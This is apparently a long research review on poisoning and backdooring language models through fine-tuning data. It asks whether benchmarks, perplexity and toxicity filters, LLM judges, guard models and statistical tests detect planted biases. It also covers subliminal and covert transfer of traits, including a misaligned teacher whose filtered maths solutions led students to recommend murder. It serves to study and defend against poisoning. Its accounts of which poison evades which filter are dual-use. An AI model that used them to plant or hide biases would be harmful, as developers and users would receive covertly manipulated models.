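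In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored versions of six models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a clean control for each configuration. One planted behaviour was hostility to Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no trigger word. In the strongest version for each model, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. The backdoored models still scored within about 2.5 points of their clean controls on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to).

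The gap between poisoned and clean models is therefore about as large as the gap between poisoned models and their originals in PoisonForge. This fits the claim that harmless fine-tuning moves scores as much as poisoning does, but testing that directly would require fine-tuning several clean models that differ only in their random seed and measuring how far their scores spread. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a simpler check of this kind, comparing two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. Without such a baseline, a defender who sees a two-point drop has no good way to tell whether it is suspicious.

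### The benchmark that did move

The result was different on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. In a summary of the ToxScreen work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that accuracy differed from the clean controls by −7.5 to +10 points. With 817 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 2.5 points, so a 10-point shift is unlikely to be due to chance. The direction of the shift also varied with the type of attack. Models that complied with harmful requests when triggered tended to score lower than their controls, while models that had learned to be negative tended to score higher.

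Hardly any TruthfulQA questions could have activated these behaviours, so $\pi\delta$ cannot explain the shifts. What fails is the assumption that poisoning leaves all other answers alone. If accuracy outside the activation condition falls by $\varepsilon$, the total fall is

$$\pi\delta + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon$$

With $\pi$ close to zero, almost all of a shift in the TruthfulQA score comes from $\varepsilon$, the side effect on ordinary questions. A negative $\varepsilon$ means the score rises. An attack can thus have very little spillover and still change the model in ways that affect a benchmark score.

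Hughes and colleagues seem too optimistic in concluding that basic benchmark monitoring can serve as a defence. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of their models, ten times the rate in PoisonForge, and less poison may well have smaller side effects. Their controls were also trained on less data than the poisoned models. In the Elon Musk attack, the clean controls were not trained on any questions about Musk, so some of the difference may come from additional training on a new subject rather than from the hostility. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a stricter control that included ordinary answers about Biden.

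Another practical obstacle is that the shifts are measured against a clean control model, which a downloader does not have. Hughes and colleagues also assume a defender without a trusted reference model. Someone with only the finished model would see a TruthfulQA score but have nothing to compare it with. Where the attack raised the score, the developer would probably welcome the increase.

Still, the result shows that the attack can shift benchmark scores. A fine-tuner who can train a clean control model for comparison should test both models on TruthfulQA and treat a large difference in either direction as a reason to look further.

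### Covert poisoning and an unclear table

An experiment published in August 2026 used a bias benchmark and capability benchmarks to test covert poisoning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on stories and other creative writing from a model prejudiced against Muslims, after filters removed every text that mentioned Muslims.

They measured the effect with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Its ambiguous questions describe two people from different groups and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is always that it is unknown. The researchers' bias score multiplies two quantities, the error rate and the balance of stereotyped over anti-stereotyped errors. If $n_s$ of $N$ answers follow the stereotype and $n_a$ go against it, this simplifies to

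$$\text{bias score} = 100 \times \frac{n_s + n_a}{N} \times \frac{n_s - n_a}{n_s + n_a} = 100 \times \frac{n_s - n_a}{N}$$

A score of 0 means no lean either way, and 100 means every answer follows the stereotype. For Muslims, the score rose from 2.4 in the original model to 42.7 after one pass through the poisoned data and 48.8 after six. Fine-tuning on neutral creative writing left it near the original level. All the published scores for this group are multiples of 1/82, so the test probably contained only 82 questions about Muslims. The standard error of the final score would then be between 5 and 10 points, too small to cast doubt on the rise.

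The capability results are much harder to interpret. The same researchers compared the poisoned versions of three models with the originals on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and MBPP, a set of Python programming problems. Their table gives changes such as −0.03, −0.12 and +0.05, labelled as percentage points, and they conclude that capability tests would miss the attack.

A single ordinary test run could not produce the changes in the table. One question is worth 0.085 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.076 on GSM8K (1,319 questions) and 0.2 on the 500 test problems of MBPP. Six of the nine changes are smaller than one question, and the other three are not a whole number of questions. Averages over several models could produce such fractions, but it would be surprising if all nine changes were 0.12 points or less, when only three of the 36 in PoisonForge were that small.

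The numbers may instead be fractions, with 0.12 meaning 12 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B would then have lost 12 points on ARC-Challenge, 9 on GSM8K and 4 on MBPP. Any developer would notice such losses, so the conclusion would be wrong for that model. The bias would not necessarily have caused them, because the comparison is with the original model, and several passes through a few thousand pieces of creative writing might damage a model's science and arithmetic even without poison. The published table is unclear and is not good evidence that covert poisoning leaves capabilities intact or that it harms them.

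### What a bias benchmark can find

BBQ detected the bias because it avoids the problems that make capability benchmarks miss one. All its questions about Muslims are relevant to a prejudice against Muslims, so $\pi$ is high. The possible answers include the biased one, and choosing it counts as an error. Harmless fine-tuning also had little effect on the score. Training Llama-3.1-8B on neutral creative writing moved its score by 0.9 points on average over the four stereotypes the researchers tested, while training it on the poisoned writing moved it by 21.6.

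A bias benchmark can reveal a planted bias only if its designers thought of that bias in advance. BBQ covers nine social categories, including religion, race, gender and age. It has no questions about biscuit makers, airlines or candidates for office, so a preference among them would have $\pi = 0$ on BBQ, as it does on MMLU. BBQ can also miss a bias against a group it covers if its questions don't meet the activation condition. For example, a model that insults a group only in poems, or only in reply to a certain dialect, may show no bias on BBQ.

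An average can hide even a bias that the developer anticipated. After three passes through the poisoned data, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 31.7 points for Muslims and fell by an average of 3.0 points for the seven other religious groups (counting atheists as one). The average over all eight groups rose by only 1.3 points, so a developer who looked at a single figure for religion would have seen nothing unusual. The $\pi\delta$ argument applies here too, with one group in eight as the activating share. Reading the scores group by group avoids this problem.

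A single score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. For the stereotype that men are natural leaders, OLMo-2-7B scored 17.0 before poisoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0 for Black people after six passes through data designed to plant a stereotype about them. A fixed threshold that flagged the poisoned Llama model would also have flagged the clean OLMo model.

The size of a BBQ shift is also a poor guide to how much bias users will see, and ranking biases by it can put them in the wrong order. The researchers asked the poisoned Llama models open-ended questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. For the prejudice against Muslims, BBQ rose by 46 points and the share of biased answers by 26 points. For the stereotype that poor people are lazy, BBQ rose by only 15 points, but the share of biased answers rose by 62 points, from about 19%.

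This gap may be wider for models with heavy safety training. The original Qwen3-32B chose "unknown" on 94 to 100% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 30 to 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has learned to recognise this format might keep choosing "unknown" while its essays become slanted, but the researchers did not report open-ended results for Qwen3-32B.

Adding more bias benchmarks takes little effort and would help detect familiar prejudices, but it would not reveal a preference that only the attacker knows about. Finding such a preference requires a test that doesn't start from a list of suspected biases. In *Localize-and-Detect*, for example, Sun and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model across many tasks.

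## Can poisoned examples be found by reading or scoring the data?

An attack is easiest to stop before training, when the curator still has every example in plain text. Reading 52,000 examples at a minute each would take about 870 hours, so curators rely on filters, which are programs that score each example and flag those beyond a threshold. Filters catch crude poison, such as garbled triggers and open abuse, but they mostly miss the kind a careful attacker will write, in which the responses are fluent, polite and relevant to the instruction.

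### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L/T}, \qquad L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})}$$

$L$ is the total loss on the text, so the exponent is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

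A perplexity filter removes the examples with the highest perplexity scores. It works well on triggers made of rare or random characters, and on unrelated text pasted into the middle of other text. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) describes a detector that averages perplexity over a sliding window and looks for sudden jumps. It reached 86.8% accuracy, with a false positive rate of about 10%, when the attacker inserted the poisoned text at a random place. Its true positive rate dropped sharply when the poisoned text blended in with the surrounding text.

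Fluent poisoned examples can have lower perplexity than clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues used Gemma-2-27B to score the poisoned advertising responses and the clean responses in the same training set. Average perplexity was 7.8 for the poisoned responses and 14.1 for the clean ones, so a filter that removed the highest-perplexity responses would have removed mostly clean data. The gap may be this large partly because Gemma-2-27B also wrote the poisoned responses, and models usually assign low perplexity to their own text.

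A test with a different scoring model suggests the same conclusion. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used GPT-2, a small, old model, to score the inputs of three poisoned datasets, comparing equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs for each dataset.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
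| MMLU | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval Sentiment (judging the mood of tweets) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests that sound harmful) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

Ranking examples by a partly trained model's loss on their responses failed in the same way, because the poisoned responses almost always had the lower loss.

The paper suggests that filtering in the opposite direction, by removing low-perplexity inputs, might work, and its figures support this. A randomly chosen poisoned input has lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time in TweetEval and 92% in FalseReject, though only 59% of the time in MMLU. But the defender would have to know in advance which direction to use, since a trigger of random characters raises perplexity. Clean text can also have low perplexity if it is well formed. Real tweets are full of slang and hashtags, so almost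 any well-formed sentence would stand out among them. In a dataset like Alpaca, where a language model wrote the clean responses too, the gap might well disappear.

### Toxicity and bias classifiers

Chaudhari and colleagues compared the poisoned advertising responses with clean responses to the same requests, using a toxicity classifier and two measures of bias. A classifier is a model trained on labelled text to recognise one kind of content, such as hate speech. Of the bias measures, Regard rates how favourably a text portrays people, particularly demographic groups, and Honest checks a text for hurtful words from a multilingual list.

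The toxicity score was 0% for both poisoned and clean responses, and the Honest scores were almost the same (0.008 for poisoned and 0.006 for clean). Regard rated 61.4% of the clean responses as negative, but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones. The task was to summarise product reviews, many of which are complaints, and an advertisement probably makes a complaint sound more positive. Removing negative responses would therefore discard clean examples at nearly twice the rate of poisoned ones. Removing all the non-negative responses instead would catch 67% of the poisoned ones, but also 39% of the clean ones.

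Unsurprisingly, a hate-speech detector does not find advertisements. Classifiers of this kind are suited to openly hostile poison, such as the toxic responses in the dialect experiment described earlier, and the advertising test provides little evidence of how well they would detect it. They cannot detect a bias in favour of something, or a preference for one biscuit maker over another.

### Comparing the data with a clean reference

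Some filters search a dataset for unusual features instead of checking whether each example is bad. They need a second dataset that the defender trusts.

The simplest version counts words. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, in *Insider Training* (2025), compute for each word $w$

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D_{\text{suspect}})}{f(w, D_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda / |D_{\text{ref}}|}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all words in a dataset. The small term with $\lambda = 1$ prevents division by zero when the reference does not contain the word. The filter then removes every example that contains a word with too high a ratio.

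Comparing word frequencies with a reference suits poison that repeats an uncommon word. Sun and colleagues did not test any defences in PoisonForge, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Their typical training set had about 171,000 tokens. Ten poisoned responses with five mentions of "Guatemala" each would contribute 50 occurrences, or about 290 per million tokens. If the word appeared ten times per million in the reference, it would be about 29 times as frequent in the training set, which ought to stand out. With one mention per response, the ratio would be about 6. For a planted category such as years, the ratio for each word would be lower still, since the occurrences are spread over several words.

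A semantic filter compares meanings. It turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Draganov and colleagues score example $i$ as

$$\Delta(i) = s_{\text{internal}}(i) - s_{\text{external}}(i)$$

Here $s_{\text{internal}}$ is the example's similarity to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the suspect dataset, and $s_{\text{external}}$ is its similarity to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference dataset. A high score means the example belongs to a cluster that the reference dataset lacks, so the score is suited to finding poison about one narrow subject.

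However, the filter sets $k$ to 3% of each dataset's size, which makes it unsuitable for rare poison. In a dataset of 52,000 examples, $k$ would be 1,560. If only 100 examples are poisoned, the 1,560th nearest neighbour of any of them must be clean, however tightly the poisoned examples cluster. A smaller $k$ would fix this, but would presumably also flag many small, harmless clusters.

Both filters need a threshold. Draganov and colleagues used Alpaca as the reference and ran the filters on Dolly, another clean instruction dataset. They chose thresholds so that the word-frequency filter flagged at most 5% of Dolly and the semantic-similarity filter flagged at most 1%.

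They then tried the filters on poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning, which consisted of brief answers by Gemma-3-12B to Alpaca prompts. The planted preference was for either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The poisoning was covert, as in the Catholicism experiment above, so this was a very hard test. They also tried using a language model as a judge, and as a control they removed 10% of the examples at random.

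| Filter | Share of poison flagged, turkeys | Share of poison flagged, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% |
| Language model as judge | 4% | 10% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% |
| Semantic similarity | 16% | 7% |

Models trained on the filtered data were about as biased as models trained on all of it. The tests gave no false positive rates because every example was poisoned, but the filters' calibration targets give some idea of what to expect. The word-frequency filter flagged 2% and 6% of the poison with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean data, so it did not distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. The semantic filter flagged 16% and 7% with a threshold meant to flag 1%, but this may be because the poisoned answers were much shorter than Dolly's. Running it on clean answers of the same length would show whether length was the cause. The researchers had such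 a dataset, but their results do not include filter rates for it.

The semantic filter did better when the subject was turkeys, while the other two did better when it was the United Kingdom. The difference was much larger in a separate reinforcement learning experiment, where a quarter of the prompts encouraged the model to discuss the subject. The semantic filter caught 68% of the turkey prompts, with a false positive rate of 1%, but only 6% of the prompts about the United Kingdom. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of Alpaca's examples and the United Kingdom in 2.2%, so a cluster of turkey prompts is much more unusual. This filter is therefore probably less likely to catch an attacker promoting a large country or a well-known company than one promoting something obscure.

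Thresholds calibrated on one clean dataset may also not work on another. Draganov and colleagues applied the same filters to a clean collection of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. With thresholds meant to flag 10% of clean data, the semantic filter flagged 13.6% of the collection and the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6%. The requests were unlike Alpaca, but they were not poisoned. People usually collect new data because it differs from what they already have, so a filter that treats difference as suspicious will often flag the most useful examples.

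### A language model as judge

A curator can also use a language model as a judge, asking it whether each example looks suspicious. A judge is more flexible than the other filters because it can apply any criterion that someone can put into words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues report that judges and word-frequency checks stopped standard poisoning, where the bias is visible in the text, but not covert poisoning.

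A judge may not need to look for bias at all. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each example and kept only those above a threshold. They took the method from AlpaGasus, a project that trained Alpaca on fewer but better examples. Their reasoning was that a poisoned response answers a request nobody made, such as a request to be negative about Joe Biden, and is therefore a worse answer to the actual instruction. They started with about 520 poisoned examples among 52,002. The paper gives the size and poison rate of each filtered dataset, from which one can work out how many poisoned examples were left:

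| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples left | Share of poison removed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 99% |
| Stray line in Python code | 6 | 99% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 98% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 14 | 97% |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 88% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 84% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 106 | 80% |

In the first four cases, the models trained on the filtered data behaved about as they would have without poisoning. This is one of the better results for a text filter, but the filter also removed about 82% of the clean examples. For praise of Joe Biden, the filter did slightly worse than deleting examples at random, raising the poison rate from 1% to 1.14%. The clean model already praised Biden in most of its answers, so a little more praise does not make an answer look worse.

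Deleting 82% of the clean data can be acceptable if the rest is good enough to train on. A curator who already wants a small, high-quality dataset gets some protection from poison without extra work, but someone who needs broad coverage can't delete that much.

Chaudhari and colleagues asked Qwen2-32B to score each example for bias from 1 to 10. They told it to look for a wide range of biases, since a defender does not know which one to expect. The poisoned product-review summaries got low scores, and the distribution looked the same as for clean examples from five other tasks. Clean summaries of the same reviews would have been a fairer comparison, because the tasks differ in how biased they naturally sound, and one of them involved hate speech. Qwen2-32B is also far weaker than current models, which might notice more.

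A newer judge did no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), although that attack was designed to extract other contributors' data, not to plant a bias. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and asked the judge to check each on criteria including relevance, safety and confidentiality. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 1.9% of the whole dataset, so picking examples at random would have worked as well.

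The same paper tested three anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal text looks like and flag what does not fit. Each detector scored the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2% each time. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison. The best detector by far was Context Vector Data Description, which learns a few typical patterns of normal text. When it scored only the responses, it caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It found none when it scored only the instructions, so the choice of text can matter as much as the choice of detector.

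### Why most flags are wrong

Rare poison makes most flags wrong, as the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false positive rate showed, and text filters often do worse than that. Suppose that 100 of 52,000 examples are poisoned, and that a filter has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. This is better than almost any result above. The filter flags 80 poisoned examples and 5% of the 51,900 clean ones, which is 2,595. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

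$$\frac{80}{80 + 2{,}595} \approx 3\%$$

For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%. None of the tests above shows a filter catching most of the poisoned examples at that rate.

Published precision figures mean little without the test's poison rate, because a detector's precision falls as poisoned examples become rarer. The best detector in *The Privacy Fallacy* had a precision of 37%, and its correct and incorrect flags imply a false positive rate of about 1.3%. If 100 of 52,000 examples were poisoned and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 39 poisoned examples and 670 clean ones, so its precision would be between 5% and 6%.

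The harm from low precision depends on what the curator does with the flagged examples. If the curator deletes them all, the loss of clean data matters less than the 20 poisoned examples that remain. By the rough formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their trigger attacks, cutting the poisoned examples from 100 to 20 in a dataset of this size would lower the success rate only from about 86% to about 50%.

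The curator could instead have people read the flagged examples. At a minute each, the 2,675 examples would take about 45 hours, compared with 870 hours for the whole dataset. About one in 33 would be poisoned, up from one in 520. This only helps if the readers can recognise a poisoned example, and a recipe that names a brand of butter looks harmless to someone who has just read thirty ordinary recipes.

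### Written rules for each task

A curator who knew which bias the attacker had planted could find the poisoned examples fairly easily, at least when the bias is visible. A text search would find the brand, and a judge could look for praise of the politician. But the defender does not know what to look for, while the attacker may know exactly which filters the defender uses. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an information asymmetry.

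One response is to have a judge model work out what is suspicious. In *Insider Training*, GPT-5-mini first read up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples and listed suspicious themes, then checked every example against the list. With 100 poisoned examples among 52,000, though, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none. Two poisoned examples, such as two recipes that mention the same butter, would hardly be enough to reveal a theme.

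Chaudhari and colleagues instead propose written rules for what an acceptable response to each task may contain. A judge checks each example against the rules for its task, and a person reviews the ones that break them. For example, a summary of a product review must not suggest other products, and code may only use libraries from an approved list. The approach is more promising than asking whether a response is "biased", because a judge can apply such rules without knowing which brand or library the attacker chose, but the paper does not test it.

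Rules should probably work against four of the six biases in the same paper. A rule that summaries may only contain information from the original text should catch the advertisements, the phishing links, and the meat dishes that one model suggested when summarising recipe reviews. A list of approved libraries should catch the unverified library, but it would miss code that generates predictable passwords using only ordinary functions. The sixth bias made the model set children's poems in the United States, and a rule against that would remove many good poems. Rules should also work against the planted refusals that Al Mamun and colleagues studied, since a judge can check whether a refused request was harmless without knowing which group the attacker targeted.

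Rules therefore suit tasks where the input determines most of the answer. They are weakest on open-ended tasks, where attackers also have the most freedom. Sun and colleagues chose poems and stories for PoisonForge because planted words fit naturally there but would stand out in a maths problem or a multiple-choice question. A summary can also follow every rule and still be slanted if it mentions a product's strengths but omits its faults.

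Rules for each task are also hard to use in practice because the data must first be sorted by task, and many instruction datasets have no task labels. The collection that Chaudhari and colleagues used is already sorted, but it has 1,616 tasks, and writing rules for that many would be a lot of work. Even honest contributors will break the rules, sometimes because a rule is too strict, so most of the examples sent for review may still be clean.

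For free-form tasks, the best evidence of poisoning may appear only when someone reads the examples together. In one version of the PoisonForge attack, all ten poems in a dataset mention 1997. A person who read them one after another would probably notice, but a filter that judged each poem separately would have no basis for flagging any of them, since a mention of 1997 is not suspicious on its own.

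## Can poison be caught when no single example looks wrong?

Curators can sometimes detect covert poisoning, in which no single example mentions the bias, but so far only under favourable conditions. The most direct test requires them to suspect the right bias and have access to the model that generated the data. In the published trials, every poisoned dataset also came entirely from a biased source. Filters that judge the text itself did little better than deleting examples at random, even when researchers specified what to look for.

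### Owls in lists of numbers

Research on covert poisoning grew out of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text is unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made of numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction, or from models told that they loved other animals, did not have this effect.

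More harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 solve school maths problems, then discarded every wrong answer and every solution that a judge model flagged as suspicious. A student model trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder. Students of well-behaved teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

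Cloud and colleagues also tried to detect the traits in the data. They read the most frequent outputs, asked a judge model about them, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference, but none of these methods worked. The last result is the most worrying for a curator, because the same examples did change a model that was trained on them. A more capable judge may therefore not solve the problem.

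### Which models can pass on a trait?

One explanation is that teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that in this case some transfer is almost inevitable, and the argument is short if the student's loss is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Take any input, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on it respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that takes one small step towards them, with learning rate $\eta$, changes its own weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T$, so

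$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T \rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If the teacher's outputs on that input have changed at all, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. It therefore picks up a little of whatever the teacher learned, even if the input is a list of numbers. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because the same direction would no longer correspond to the same behaviour. The proof covers a single small step, so it cannot be used to predict how strong the trait will be after a full training run.

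The experiments with numbers mostly fit this explanation. Traits did not pass reliably between different GPT models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. Nor did they pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Even between copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was inconsistent for unknown reasons. Preferences for cats and eagles passed on, but preferences for kangaroos and leopards did not.

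The training method matters too, although researchers disagree about how. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, as its title indicates. A LessWrong post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), reports the effect at every LoRA rank with suitable tuning. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found no effect in some models with the usual LoRA setup, but did find one when they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. A dataset that is harmless in one training run may therefore be harmful in another.

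Poison in ordinary text can pass between model families, so shared weights cannot explain how it spreads. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B write answers that covertly favoured Ronald Reagan, then trained other models on them. Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite president 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74%, but Gemma-4-12B, from the teacher's own family, only 6%. The clean control models never named him. Draganov and colleagues suggest that these models learn similar associations between subjects and turns of phrase during pre-training.

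*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a November 2025 post about the same kind of data, argues that the attack isn't strictly subliminal, because answers to open-ended questions keep some association with the target. It also reports that the attack can promote the wrong target, with pro-Stalin data producing a love of Lenin. Both observations suggest that the data carries some faint, imprecise meaning, which a filter might be able to detect.

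Poison still seems to work better when the model that wrote it and the model trained on it share a family. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with prejudiced creative writing described in the section on benchmarks. Mistral-7B's bias score rose by 19 points on average when a Mistral model had written the stories, but by 7 when a Llama model had. OLMo-2-7B's score rose by 14 points with its own family's stories and fell by 3 with Llama's. Training a model on another family's text therefore gives some protection, but a curator cannot rely on it.

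### What the filters knew and what they removed

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences on datasets that favoured Catholicism, Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. As in the Catholicism experiment described earlier, automatic filters had already removed the answers that visibly referred to the target. One defence, included for comparison, deletes a random 10% of the examples.

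Two of the filters, word frequency and a judge model, came in an uninformed and an informed version. The informed versions had more help than any real defender could expect. The paraphrasing defence did not need to find the poison, since GPT-5.1-mini simply rewrote every answer. The last two columns of this table give the share of questions such as "Name your favourite president" to which the fine-tuned model answered with the target, averaged over the four targets:

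| Defence | What it had to go on | Poison removed | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 52% | 32% |
| Random removal | Nothing | 10% | 56% | 51% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | Ordinary Alpaca answers for comparison | 4–5% | 50% | 38% |
| Word frequency, informed | A clean version of the same dataset | 4–5% | 48% | 43% |
| Judge, uninformed | A warning that the data might contain poison | 0.1–1.2% | 54% | 46% |
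| Judge, informed | The target, the method and signs to look for | 1.4–5.8% | 52% | 37% |
| Paraphrasing | Nothing | All answers rewritten | 39% | 34% |

Clean control models never named the target, so the bias survived every defence in the table.

The uninformed filters mostly flagged examples for reasons unrelated to the poison. The word-frequency filter reacted to code formatting, and the judge removed harmless items such as randomly generated passwords. The judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a larger share than in any poisoned one. The informed judge found real traces of the bias. In the pro-British data, it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as two examples of liquids, and another that wrote the equation of a straight line as y = mx + c, the usual British form. But these traces were a small part of the data, and the bias remained without them.

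The judge's detection rate is low partly because the same model had already helped to screen the data, so a different or stronger judge would be a fairer test. Judges can find some covert messages when they know what to look for. Draganov and colleagues gave GPT-5 the codebook for a different attack, which encodes information in the wording of answers, and it caught all 1,035 encoded examples and flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge can't be given the same help with a diffuse preference, because it has no codebook.

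Differences of a few points in the table mean little, since each result behind the averages comes from a single training run. For example, OLMo-2 named Stalin 2% of the time with no defence and 35% after random removal, even though random removal is very unlikely to have strengthened the poison. Paraphrasing probably has a real effect, since it gave a lower rate than random removal in all eight combinations of open-weight student and target, by 17 points on average. It seems to weaken the bias but is far from removing it, and it also means training on another model's wording.

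Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defences with GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, as the student. Four of them search for unusual examples among the embeddings, including spectral signatures, which the next section covers. The bias survived all four. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poisoned and clean examples to distinguish clean data from each of the four targets. The paper gives its accuracy as both 30% and 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin, the target it recognised best, but the other three preferences remained at rates of 34 to 56%.

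People might notice patterns that these filters miss, but Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human readers. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) did, using a different kind of data. Its participants identified the hidden behaviour 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. An auditing language model identified it 57% of the time, which suggests that human review is not the best use of a curator's budget here.

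### Why this is not a test of a 1% attack

Every example in these datasets is poisoned unless Draganov and colleagues state otherwise. Even the version that depends on mentions of Reagan used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000. As reported earlier, the strength of the covert preference depended on the poisoned share, so the results do not directly apply to an attack with a poison rate of 1%, where the model might never develop the preference.

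A fully poisoned dataset is also an unfair test of some of the filters. Methods that look for unusual embeddings rely on a poisoned minority standing out from a clean majority, which this dataset lacked. Their failure here is weak evidence of how they would perform against rare poison.

Diluting the data is a possible defence, as Draganov and colleagues point out, but it requires a lot of trusted clean data. The type of data also matters. Answers to very open-ended prompts produced the target more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open ones. Cho and colleagues found no meaningful increase in bias from maths solutions, which leave little choice of words. A curator with limited time should probably check stories, advice and opinions most closely.

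### Guard models

Many developers screen training data with guard models, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Cho and colleagues ran two of them, Llama-Guard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on four sets of biased creative writing and one of biased code, about 30,000 examples in all. Llama-Guard flagged 85 examples, 3 of them in categories that cover hatred or discrimination. Qwen3Guard flagged 425, with 92 in such categories. The researchers read the examples in those categories and found none that expressed the planted stereotype.

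They attribute the flags to the dark themes of fiction, citing the much lower flag rate for code. The comparison omits the most useful baseline, creative writing from an unbiased teacher. Dark themes also don't explain some of the flagged examples. When asked for a short poem about nature, the teacher recommended Adolf Hitler's landscape paintings. A curator who read this response would have good reason to ask where the data came from, even though it does not reveal a prejudice against Muslims.

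### Testing a dataset for one suspected bias

A more promising approach measures the whole dataset at once. It builds on an account of hidden effects by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Let $s$ be a statement placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls". The probability that a model gives response $r$ to prompt $p$ is then approximately log-linear:

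$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \psi(s)^{\top}\phi(p,r)$$

The vector $\psi(s)$ depends only on the statement, and $\phi(p,r)$ only on the example. If an example's vector points even slightly in the direction of $\psi(s)$, the statement makes that example slightly more probable. Training on one such example has almost no effect, but training on thousands moves the model towards behaving as if it had received the statement. The example vectors are roughly similar across model families, which would explain how a bias can pass between them.

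Lecture notes from MIT describe this as amplifying the model's existing tendencies rather than adding new ones. Consistent with that, Cho and colleagues found that planting stereotypes raised the share of biased answers by 26 to 62 points, while planting their opposites, such as the idea that poor people are diligent, moved the results by only 2 to 5 points.

Cho and colleagues turn the same mathematics into a screening test:

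1. Choose a statement $s_b$ of the suspected bias, such as "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous."
2. For each example $i$, measure how much the statement changes the log-probability of the response:

$$w_i = \log \frac{P(r_i \mid s_b, p_i)}{P(r_i \mid p_i)}$$

3. Average the shifts over the dataset to get $\bar{w}_{\text{target}}$.
4. Repeat this with 20 control statements that have the same grammar but harmless content, such as "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable." This gives 20 averages, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
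5. Flag the dataset if

$$z = \frac{\bar{w}_{\text{target}} - \mu}{\sigma} > 3$$

Adding any sentence to the prompt changes the probabilities, so the controls are needed to tell whether the suspected bias fits the data unusually well. Clean data should exceed the threshold less than 0.5% of the time.

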